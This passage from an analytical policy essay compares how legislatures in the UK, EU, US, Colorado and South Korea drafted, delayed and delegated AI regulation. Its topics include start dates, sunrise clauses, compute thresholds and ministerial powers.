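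A week before the UK government's report on copyright and AI appeared, the House of Lords again called for mandatory transparency, according to Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*. Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government replied in August 2026 that it was still considering such a duty as part of a review announced in March. In October a Commons committee chair wrote to ask which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright and when the review would appear (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

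All three of Kidron's deadlines would have passed by then. The report was published on 18 March, so ministers would have had to produce draft regulations by June 2026 under 49B or September under 49D, or a draft bill by June under 49F. None of these versions guaranteed a working duty, because Parliament would still have had to approve the regulations or pass the bill, but each would have given members a definite text to amend or reject.

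The act therefore does poorly on correcting known problems before passage. Ministers agreed that creators lacked information, but the act still does not require developers to provide it. Its reporting duties do well on timing, since ministers met the deadline. But the duties were easy to carry out, and the act did not require ministers to decide anything afterwards.

### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

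The European Union's Parliament and Council work much like two chambers, although the EU has no upper house in the usual sense. Their successive versions of the AI Act show how the rules on general-purpose AI developed.

| Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No specific rules |
| Draft by the Council's presidency, November 2021 | Outside the act unless somebody supplied or used it for a purpose the act covered |
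| Council position, December 2022 | High-risk requirements for systems that people might use in high-risk ways, with the Commission to adapt them later |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Direct duties on developers of "foundation models", the large models that underlie many products |
| Final act, 2024 | Basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful |

This work began before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Slovenia, which chaired the Council's talks in late 2021, had raised the subject a year earlier, and the Council's text of December 2022 was largely complete a few days before the release. After the release, negotiators wanted a different kind of rule. The Council's version depended on how people might use a system, while the Parliament's applied to the companies that trained the models, whatever their customers did with them.

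The Parliament wanted developers to test for and reduce foreseeable risks, document their models and register them. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used in training.

The trilogue nearly broke down over these duties. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct should replace binding rules for foundation models. Negotiators reached a compromise in talks from 6 to 8 December, including one session of about 22 hours. All developers of general-purpose models would have to provide documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers whose models posed "systemic risk" would also have to test those models for serious dangers, protect them against theft and report incidents. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than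 10^25 computing operations.

Negotiators announced the deal before they had a complete legal text. Officials worked out much of the wording over the following weeks, and national ambassadors approved it in February 2024. The finished act left open how much a company could modify somebody else's model before becoming legally responsible for the result, and how detailed the training summary had to be. It defined a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality" but gave no clear test for it.

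The Commission answered these questions in July 2025, weeks before the duties applied on 2 August. Its guidelines used 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model was general-purpose. They also treated a company that modified a model as its provider if the changes took more than a third of the original training computation. A code of practice explaining how to comply was due by 2 May but came out on 10 July.

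The act covers the technology well partly by luck. ChatGPT happened to appear during the negotiations, before the Parliament had settled its position, so the Parliament could respond without starting a new law.

The act does less well on whether companies could apply its duties on time. The duties for high-risk systems were postponed. Those for general-purpose AI began on schedule, but developers had little time to study the guidance. The length of the whole procedure did not cause this, since almost 32 months passed between the proposal and the political deal, but negotiators settled one of the hardest subjects in the last three days. With a few more weeks, they could have answered some of the questions they left to the Commission.

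The EU act also contains a weaker form of the duty that Kidron wanted. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but the summary does not have to list every work, so an author may not be able to tell whether a developer used a particular book.

### The US moratorium on state AI laws

In the United States, the Senate removed an AI provision that many members of the House of Representatives had barely examined. The House had passed the provision on 22 May 2025 as part of a large budget bill, by 215 votes to 214. It imposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state and local laws regulating AI, a form of preemption. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill if she had.

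The Senate took up the bill under reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster but is meant only for provisions that affect the budget. To meet that requirement, Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the moratorium into a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money, so a state would have had to choose between its AI laws and the funding. As with Kidron's amendments, rules about public money changed the substance of the proposal.

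In late June, Cruz and another Republican senator, Marsha Blackburn, agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium. It exempted laws on subjects such as child safety and the use of people's voices and likenesses, but only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics said this condition could cancel the exemptions, and Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. The House accepted the Senate's version two days later.

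Opposition to preemption was less complete than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted for removal after the compromise collapsed, and some other senators who wanted preemption probably did the same because it could no longer pass. President Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order that December, and supporters of preemption proposed a three-year version in 2026.

The tests of quality help to assess the moratorium's wording, but they do not settle whether states should regulate AI, on which people can reasonably disagree. The moratorium's definitions were broad enough to raise doubts about laws on ordinary decision-making software, and it offered no federal rules to replace the state laws it suspended, so even a supporter of national rules could have wanted a better text. Members knew about these problems before the final vote, because a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys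 general had criticised the moratorium in May.

The Senate took 40 days to remove the moratorium, and the result was worth the short delay. However, it put nothing in the moratorium's place. Companies still faced different laws in different states, and Congress had not settled which parts of AI regulation should be national. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since a veto is better at preserving existing law than at producing new law.

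### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act fared worse because the second chamber never voted on it. The bill would have required online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to children, including eating disorders and sexual exploitation. In response to fears that state officials would use the bill to suppress material for gay and transgender young people, its Senate sponsors focused the duty on platform design and removed the power of state attorneys general to enforce that duty before the Senate passed the bill.

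On 30 July 2024 the Senate passed the bill, combined with a children's privacy measure, by 91 votes to 3. A House committee approved a narrower version in September, but Republican leaders, worried about free speech, did not bring it to the floor. The bill died when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Its sponsors reintroduced it that May, and a House version published in December left out the duty of care.

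The free-speech objection was serious. In August 2024 a federal appeals court kept part of a California children's online safety law on hold because it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The California law differed from the Senate bill, but the ruling gave House members good reason to examine the bill's duty of care closely. A clearer duty might have had a better chance of surviving in court.

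The House could have passed its own wording and negotiated with the Senate. It did neither, so the chambers never had two texts to reconcile, and no representative had to vote against protecting children online. In the UK dispute, by contrast, the Commons answered each Lords amendment within six days and had to give its reasons in writing. The answers did not satisfy Kidron, but she learned from them what to change in the next version.

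## Delayed start dates

A law may not start to apply until a year or more after it passes, usually for good reasons. Companies need time to change their products and train their staff, and the government may have to set up a regulator. If the law requires something technical, such as accuracy or resistance to cyberattack, engineers also have to agree on what that means and how to test for it.

EU product law depends heavily on this technical work. Legislators set general requirements, and European standards bodies then write harmonised standards, which explain in detail how to meet them. Regulators presume that a product complies if its maker has followed the standard. A company can show compliance in other ways, but that tends to cost more and leaves it less sure of the result. Some products also need a check by an independent testing organisation, which a national authority has to approve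 first.

### Fixed dates, staged dates and sunrise clauses

The simplest choice is one fixed date for the whole law, which is easy to plan around but requires legislators to guess how long preparation will take. Staged dates give each group of duties its own start. In the EU's AI Act, the bans took effect six months after entry into force and the duties for general-purpose AI after a year. The high-risk duties were to follow in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and in August 2027 for systems inside regulated products such as lifts and toys.

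A sunrise clause starts a duty once a condition is met, such as the publication of standards, rather than on a date guessed in advance. Its drafters have to decide what must be ready, who confirms that it is, and how much time companies get after that. They also need to set a final date on which the duty starts even if the condition has not been met. Without one, the duty might never apply, and companies that dislike it would have a reason to work slowly on the technical standards they help to write.

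### How the EU moved its deadline

On 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the AI Act's first high-risk duties were due to begin, the European Commission proposed postponing them in a bill known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cites missing standards and guidance, and delays in naming the national authorities and testing organisations that would apply the rules.

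The bill contained a sunrise clause, which tied the start of the duties to a Commission decision. The decision would confirm that companies had enough support, in the form of standards, official specifications or the Commission's own guidelines. The duties would start six months after the decision for stand-alone systems and twelve months after it for systems in products, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, explains that publishing standards would not have been enough without the decision.

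The table shows how this would have worked for stand-alone systems.

| Date of the Commission's decision | Start under the sunrise clause | Start under the final law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | 1 March 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| No decision | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

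The sunrise clause could therefore have made the duties start earlier than they now will, but never later. Parliament and the Council both removed it and made the final dates the start dates. According to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they were concerned that companies would not know when the rules would take effect. The clause guaranteed only six months' notice, which is not long to redesign a product.

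The fixed start date gives certainty, but people will have to wait until December 2027 for the protection even if the standards are ready early. If the standards are late again, the duties will begin without them unless the EU passes another law. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that came out of the bill, calls on the Commission to have supporting measures ready "in due time", but a preamble does not create a binding duty.

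Parliament and the Council failed to reach a deal in April 2026, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports, but reached one on 7 May. After final approval in June, the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. It had taken eight months to give companies a definite date. If the law had missed the old deadline, the original duties would have applied, probably without the standards.

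### What else changed

When legislators amended the AI Act to delay its start dates, they also made other changes. They removed machinery from the act's direct scope and left it to the EU's machinery law, which the Commission must update by August 2028. They narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so fewer systems count as high-risk. Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level.

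They also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Commission had not proposed it, but both Parliament and the Council wanted it. A developer may not market a system intended for this purpose, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards, such as content filters. A person or company using an AI system breaks the ban only by using it for that purpose. Artistic nudes that do not realistically show an identifiable person fall outside the ban.

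The ban applies from 2 December 2026, little more than four months after publication. It could start so soon because developers already knew how to filter images and refuse requests, and nobody had to wait for a new testing organisation. Most of the act's transparency duties kept their date of 2 August 2026, as White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026) points out. Providers of generative AI already on the market got four extra months to mark their output as artificial, instead of the six the Commission had proposed.

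The new dates also let more systems avoid the high-risk duties, possibly for years. The duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before they start, unless its design later changes significantly. The maker can also keep selling new units of the same model. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt, although under the old date it would have had to comply from its launch. Software usually changes often, so the exemption will be limited, but the rule gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major redesigns. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

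### The arguments for and against postponement

Businesses mostly welcomed the postponement but disagreed about its form. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, sets out their positions. The technology industry group CCIA Europe wanted fixed dates. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the start date linked to standards and official guidance, because its members need to be able to rely on them. Telecommunications companies asked for a full year after the standards were in place.

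Before the Commission published its bill, civil society groups and trade unions had called for a halt to any reopening of the AI Act. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay and argued that the changes went far beyond targeted amendments. Campaigners had some success on other points. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk, but Parliament and the Council kept the requirement in a simpler form after data protection authorities had also opposed its removal.

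The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. Niestadt notes that EU guidelines call for one when the Commission has a choice between policy options. The Commission argued that the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. That argument is hard to accept, since Parliament and the Council came up with an obvious alternative, fixed dates, within four months.

The Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Even the higher figure is less than 50 cents for each person in the EU, and it doesn't account for any harm that the duties would have prevented during the delay. That harm could easily outweigh the savings, though duties that companies don't know how to carry out would not have prevented much of it.

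### What a firm gained or lost by preparing on time

This example uses invented figures to show where the gains and losses come from. A firm with one stand-alone high-risk product spent €300,000 to be ready by August 2026, while a competitor put off the same work.

| Effect of the 16-month postponement on the firm that was ready | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Compliance work it now did not need, at €5,000 a month | −€80,000 |
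| Interest on €300,000 spent 16 months early, at 5% a year | −€20,000 |
| Redoing a fifth of the work when the standards appear | −€60,000 |
| Avoiding a 20% rise in experts' fees during the rush of 2027 | +€60,000 |
| Net result compared with the competitor | −€100,000 |

If the date had held, the competitor might have had to take its product off the market for some months. If that had cost it €400,000 in profit, preparing on time would have been worthwhile unless the chance of postponement was above 80%. With a 50% chance of postponement, the firm that prepares is €150,000 better off on average, while with a 90% chance it is €50,000 worse off.

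After one postponement, firms will think another more likely, so fewer will prepare. When the next deadline approaches, their lack of preparation becomes an argument for postponing it again.

The table leaves out some benefits of early work. Testing may reveal faults that would have harmed customers, and a hospital or bank may prefer a supplier that can document how its system works. Test results, records of training data and lists of the AI systems in use are likely to stay useful whatever the final rules are, but paperwork designed for one legal procedure is more likely to be wasted.

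### Colorado replaced its law before it started

Colorado's AI Act covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing and health care. It never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations in May 2024 and asked the legislature to revise it before its start date in February 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that year, they agreed only to postpone the start date to 30 June 2026.

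A working group that included lawmakers and officials from the governor's and attorney general's offices then tried to resolve the deadlock. The legislature passed a replacement in May 2026, and Polis signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old act was due to start. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The comparison below combines two law firms' summaries, Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

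| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that are a "substantial factor" in important decisions | Those that "materially influence" them |
| General duty to take reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments and risk-management programmes | Required | Not required |
| Disclosure to the people affected | Required | Required |
| Detailed rules from the attorney general | Optional | Mandatory |

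The privacy group EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. Technology companies had feared that the original act would drive businesses away from Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The dispute was mainly about what the law should require, rather than about missing standards as in the EU, so a later start date could not have settled it.

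A company that had prepared for Colorado's 2024 act lost more than its European counterpart. Colorado no longer requires the impact assessments and risk-management programmes at all, while the EU's high-risk duties still exist, so most of the work towards them will eventually count. Shook, Hardy & Bacon still suggest that companies keep an inventory of their AI systems, because it will help them give the notices that Colorado's new law requires.

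Even the new date is not entirely secure. According to LawFuel, enforcement depends on the attorney general's rules, which a court stay was holding up, and a federal challenge could still override the law. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the EU's delay to the same concern about overregulation that led Colorado to reconsider. The EU deal came only a week before Polis signed, so it can't have started the process, but it may have made Colorado's retreat easier to defend.

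### South Korea started on time but suspended its fines

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026 as planned. Among other things, companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, such as a system that screens loan applications. They must also label AI-made content that people could mistake for reality. A company that fails to label generative AI could be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,400), according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*.

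For at least the first year, however, the Ministry of Science and ICT is generally not imposing fines or opening investigations. It makes exceptions for cases involving deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, as Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

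That criticism is fair as far as penalties go, but the Korean approach has advantages over a postponement. The duties are already law, so a careful company has a reason to comply, and the ministry can see which rules cause trouble before it fines anyone. It can also step in if something goes badly wrong. Parliament did not have to reopen the act, so companies had no chance to have its duties rewritten along with the start date.

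The weakness is that "at least" a year has no upper limit, so the ministry in effect controls when enforcement begins. The Commission would have had similar control under the EU's sunrise clause, but that clause set a final date. Companies may conclude that South Korea's duties are optional. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* also finds that many implementation difficulties remained after nearly 13 months of preparation between the act's passage and its start.

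### A long lead time invites a second round of lobbying

| | EU high-risk duties | Colorado's AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned time to prepare | 24 months for stand-alone systems | About 20 months | About 13 months |
| What moved | The dates and some duties | The date, then most of the law | Fines and investigations |
| Who moved it | Parliament and the Council | The state legislature | A ministry |

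The period before a law starts is a good time to attack it. Companies can already see the costs of consultants and testing, while the people the law is meant to protect have not yet received any benefit they would miss. Few people have built jobs or businesses around the law, so it lacks the defenders who make older statutes what Dickinson and Frazier call "sticky". Opponents also know exactly how long they have to act before the law starts.

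Opponents of a law have a stronger case for delaying it when the standards it relies on are not ready, even if they did nothing to hold up the standards. They can ask for a later start date, which sounds modest, and then for changes to the duties while the law is open for amendment. In the EU, this led to a delay and some narrower rules. In Colorado, the first postponement gave opponents time to negotiate a different law.

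These cases do not prove that lobbying caused the changes, since the EU's standards really were late and Colorado's governor had doubts from the beginning. Campaigners for stricter rules also used the EU's second round, most clearly to win the ban on sexual images. A long lead time doesn't always end in postponement. Australia's social media law left a year for preparation, and its main duty began on schedule.

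### Is postponing better than enforcing an unworkable duty?

Supporters of postponement usually argue that delaying a duty is better than enforcing one that nobody can carry out. They are sometimes plainly right, because if a product needs an independent check and no approved organisation exists to do it, enforcement punishes a company for the government's failure. When the requirements are unclear, companies may also spend money on the wrong things, and regulators in different countries may interpret the same words differently.

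By early 2026, postponing at least some of the EU's high-risk duties was probably better than enforcing them all that August. But the case for delay doesn't justify everything the EU postponed. Harmonised standards are optional, so companies could have complied without them, though for many this would have been expensive and uncertain. Some of the postponed duties, such as record-keeping and human oversight, also depend less on standards than others, such as proving that a system is accurate and robust. Legislators could have started the easier duties on time and delayed fines for the rest, as South Korea did.

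The defence also leaves out why the duty was unworkable. Some of the delay in the EU came from governments that had not named their authorities. A postponement takes pressure off those governments as well as companies, and unless something else changes, the governments may be no readier at the next deadline. In Colorado, the argument about unworkable duties was mixed up with a disagreement over whether the state should impose them at all. A legislature that wants to drop a duty should say so and vote on it, since a series of short delays leaves everybody unsure whether it will ever apply.

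### Drafting a start date that holds

A later legislature can always change a start date, but good drafting can give it fewer reasons to do so. Drafters can start by sorting duties by how much preparation time each needs. A ban on a well-understood abuse may need only a few months, and record-keeping perhaps a year. Only duties that depend on new standards or testing organisations should wait until those are in place.

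Guidance and standards should be due well before the duty they support begins. The EU's 2026 law leaves more time for some rules than for others. The Commission must publish its guidelines for AI in regulated products by 1 August 2027, a year before the duties for those products apply. Its guidance on monitoring AI systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties for stand-alone systems begin.

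If a standard might still be late, the law can include a narrow extension. For example, if the standard for a duty has not been published a year before the duty's start date, that date alone could be moved back once, by six months, and the body responsible would have to explain the delay publicly. This keeps most of the flexibility of a sunrise clause and gives companies a latest possible start date. It also avoids reopening the whole act, and the EU's act already provides for regular reviews of its content.

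A postponement should not enlarge the exemption for existing products. Drafters can tie the exemption to the original start date, so that anything launched during the delay must comply once the duties begin. They can also set a date by which even older systems must comply, as the EU did for systems that public authorities use.

Firms that prepare on time deserve some protection too. The law could accept their assessments for, say, two years after the duty starts, even if the final standard differs slightly. In the example above, this would save the firm most of the €60,000 it would otherwise spend redoing its work, at least for those two years. If legislators want a lenient first year, they can suspend fines in the act itself, with a fixed end date and, as in South Korea, exceptions for serious harm.

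## Leaving details to ministers and regulators

The EU needed eight months and a full legislative procedure to change some dates in the AI Act. Legislators can avoid much of that work by putting only the lasting duties in the statute and letting a minister, commission or regulator update the technical parts. For instance, a statute might require developers to test dangerous models, while a regulator decides which models count as dangerous. This is the main alternative to making the legislature faster, but it gives legislators less say over the resulting rules.

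### How a delegated power works

A delegated power lets someone make or change rules without a new act. The statute sets out who holds the power, what they may use it for and what procedure they must follow. UK ministers usually use such powers through a statutory instrument, a legal document that becomes law without going through the stages of a bill. British politicians call a minister's power to amend an act of Parliament a Henry VIII power, after the king who legislated by proclamation.

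Legislators and courts keep some control over what the holder does.

| Check | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval vote | Rules take effect only if legislators vote for them | The UK's "affirmative procedure", which needs a vote in both Houses |
| Objection period | Rules take effect unless legislators object in time | Three months under the EU's AI Act, or six if Parliament or the Council asks for longer |
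| Time limit on the power | The power ends on a set date unless somebody extends it | Five years under the AI Act, extended automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| Court review | Judges can cancel rules that go beyond the power | UK regulations and US agency rules |

An approval vote is a weaker check than it sounds. Members of the UK Parliament can accept or reject a statutory instrument but cannot amend it, so they would have to reject a whole set of rules to remove one bad one, which they almost never do. An objection period is weaker still, because opponents have to organise a majority before the deadline. In the European Parliament, that means a majority of all members, including those who are absent.

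In the United States, a federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then issues a final version. Congress can overturn the rule, but the President can veto that decision, so companies that dislike a rule usually go to court.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a number of computing operations above which an AI model falls under stricter rules. Developers can estimate how many operations a model will need before they start training it, but they cannot test it for dangerous abilities until there is a model to test. The right threshold changes as training methods improve.

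The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can change this threshold or add other indicators through a delegated act, which is a rule it makes under powers given to it by a law. It can also designate an individual model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

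In June 2026, members of both parties in the US House of Representatives proposed a national AI framework that would suspend state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The draft's threshold for training compute is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's.

That difference matters a lot, because most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Some of them were among the most capable models available. The count includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic's largest models may still have taken more than 10^26 operations.

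The table applies each threshold to four invented models.

| Model | EU threshold of 10^25 | House draft's threshold of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 5 × 10^24 operations | Outside, unless the Commission designates it | Outside |
| Mediocre and inefficiently trained, 4 × 10^25 | Inside, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Outside |
| Highly capable and efficiently trained, 6 × 10^25 | Inside | Outside |
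| Highly capable and very large, 3 × 10^26 | Inside | Inside |

Dickinson and Frazier worried that thresholds would end up covering ordinary models, as the EU's does in the second row. The Claude figures show the opposite error, in which a powerful model falls below the threshold because its developer trained it efficiently. Lowering the threshold would cover more of these powerful models but also more ordinary ones.

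Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report in Chinese. He said that since June 2026 the company has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for models from large developers. He also said that reliance on the higher threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

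The next table shows how quickly lawmakers could correct such a number, and how far the computation needed for a given ability would fall in the meantime. It assumes that better methods cut that computation to a third each year, so an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 25 months. The times for the delegated acts include an assumed period of preparation.

| Route to a new threshold | Time taken | Operations then needed for an ability that took 10^26 at the start |
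|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act, prepared in 3 months | 6 months | 5.8 × 10^25 |
| EU delegated act, prepared in 6 months, with the longer objection period | 12 months | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| New EU law, at the average pace for first-reading deals | 17 months | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| New US statute that takes a full two-year Congress | 24 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Delegation roughly halves the drift in the EU, but even with the fast route, the threshold is somewhat out of date when it takes effect. A regulator could allow for this by setting the threshold lower than current models require. If Congress fixed the threshold at 10^26 in a statute and gave nobody the power to change it, it would be wrong by a factor of nine after two years.

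California has taken a middle course. SB 53 also uses 10^26, but from 2027 a state department must recommend updates every year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. This keeps the decision with elected members, but each change requires a new bill.

Changing the computing-power threshold may not be enough if computing power stops being a useful measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it for limits. Pretraining loss does not reflect the later reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, so a limit on loss alone could miss abilities gained at that stage. The Commission's power to add other measures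 is therefore at least as valuable as its power to change the threshold. Adding measures also gives the Commission more discretion, since a new measure can cover companies that nobody had in mind when the act passed.

### The UK's power to rewrite online safety law

On 2 March 2026 UK ministers proposed to close the Online Safety Act's gap on one-to-one chatbots by amending the Crime and Policing Bill, a long bill mainly about other subjects. The amendment would give them a much broader power than one to change a number. The *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), which the Home Office issued with two other departments, says ministers wanted to act quickly after a consultation, without "waiting for another suitable bill", and could not put detailed duties in this bill because the consultation had not finished.

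The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now lets the Secretary of State amend almost any part of the Online Safety Act by regulations, to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit or assist certain serious offences. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if it produces very little. The regulations can impose duties on AI companies, extend Ofcom's power to fine them, exempt some kinds of service and change the Online Safety Act's definitions. They cannot change that act's section on the meaning of "harm". Both Houses must approve the regulations, but the power to make them has no expiry date.

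The Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, objected within a week of the proposal. England and Fox (2026), in *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny*, point out that the clause's list of what regulations may include does not limit the power to those things. Ministers could create new criminal offences or fees, or give themselves further powers that need less approval. Jonathan Hall, the official reviewer of terrorism laws, noted that the offences could apply to users as well as companies. Ministers justified the power by saying, more or less, that they lacked time to develop a policy, but under the government's own guidance for departments that is unlikely to justify a delegated power.

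The timing made this worse because the Commons had finished its detailed work on the bill in June 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). MPs therefore could not examine the power in committee. They first considered it on 14 April 2026, along with the rest of the Lords' 532 amendments (House of Commons Library, 2026).

Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records several objections that peers raised to the power on 18 March. Lord Russell, who had served on the committee that examines statutory instruments, said that the quality of many was "lamentable" and that they often arrived without an impact assessment. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, wanted a stricter procedure for important changes and a promise that ministers would not use the power on services unrelated to AI. Lord Davies, for the Conservatives, warned that a future government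 could use it to remove all regulation of AI.

Davies's example probably goes too far. In the act, "amend" does include "repeal", but regulations must serve the purpose of reducing harm, and a court could strike down a wholesale repeal that increased it. Narrower changes, such as generous exemptions for some companies, would be much harder to challenge. Another opponent complained at third reading that parliamentarians would have "no say", which is also an exaggeration, since either House can reject the regulations.

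Baroness Kidron, who had led the fight over copyright, proposed amendments that would have made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to supply a chatbot that produced certain dangerous material or that nobody had assessed for that risk. According to Parallel Parliament, she complained that the government's version did not define a chatbot, dealt only with illegal content and set no time limit. Rules in primary legislation are guaranteed a debate but can still be poorly drafted, and her version had gaps too. Davies asked whether the offence would apply to the engineer, the chief executive or the app store, and the wording did not make this clear.

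The Lords voted for both the power and the offences. The government opposed the offences and offered instead to report on its progress by the end of the year. On 16 April Kidron asked the Lords to insist on her amendments, calling the offer "process not action", as Parallel Parliament records. The bill went back and forth between the two Houses until 27 April and became law two days later. The act contains the ministerial power and the reporting duty that the government had offered in place of the offences.

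Ministers must publish the report by 31 December 2026 unless they put draft regulations before Parliament first. The act does not require them to make any regulations. If they publish the report on the deadline, almost ten months will have passed since they asked for the power, which is longer than the Data (Use and Access) Bill spent in Parliament.

It is therefore unclear how much time the power saved. England and Fox say Parliament can approve regulations within weeks, but could also pass a short, focused bill in weeks or even days. The UK's 2014 surveillance act shows the danger of relying on such fast bills. Still, most of the delay over chatbots came from deciding what the rules should be, which ministers had to do under either method. They could have promised to introduce a bill once the consultation ended, and MPs could have amended it.

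### The US proposal to block unsafe models

A group of US senators has been considering a different kind of delegation, a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) sets out the terms that Reuters reported in September 2026. A developer could challenge the government's decision in federal court. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The bill would also override state AI laws.

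Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

A blocking power can work much faster than a new rule because officials need to assess only one product. Developers can appeal to a court, which protects them against arbitrary decisions. But if the block stays in place during the appeal, a developer that wins could still lose months of sales. If the developer can release the model in the meantime, the block protects nobody from a model whose weights people can download, because the copies can't be recalled. Congress would need to specify in the statute whether the block applies during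 an appeal and how strong the government's evidence must be.

The talks among Senate leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar then stalled. Cruz, whose committee would handle the bill, had already cancelled a markup before the August recess. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that by 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar were saying there would be no committee action before the November election. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, between the election and the new Congress. At about the same time, a Republican objected to a separate AI safety bill backed by Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The senators have very little time left to pass a blocking power before this Congress ends.

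### The EU's code of practice

For general-purpose AI, the EU used a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the AI Act's duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, researchers and campaigners. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, while those that don't sign must show this another way.

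Neither Parliament nor the Council had to approve the code, so its drafters could go into more detail than legislators would have had time for. They published a first draft in November 2024 and two more by March 2025, but the final version was late.

| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Code ready | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 |
| Duties begin | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Time for developers to study the code | 92 days | 23 days |

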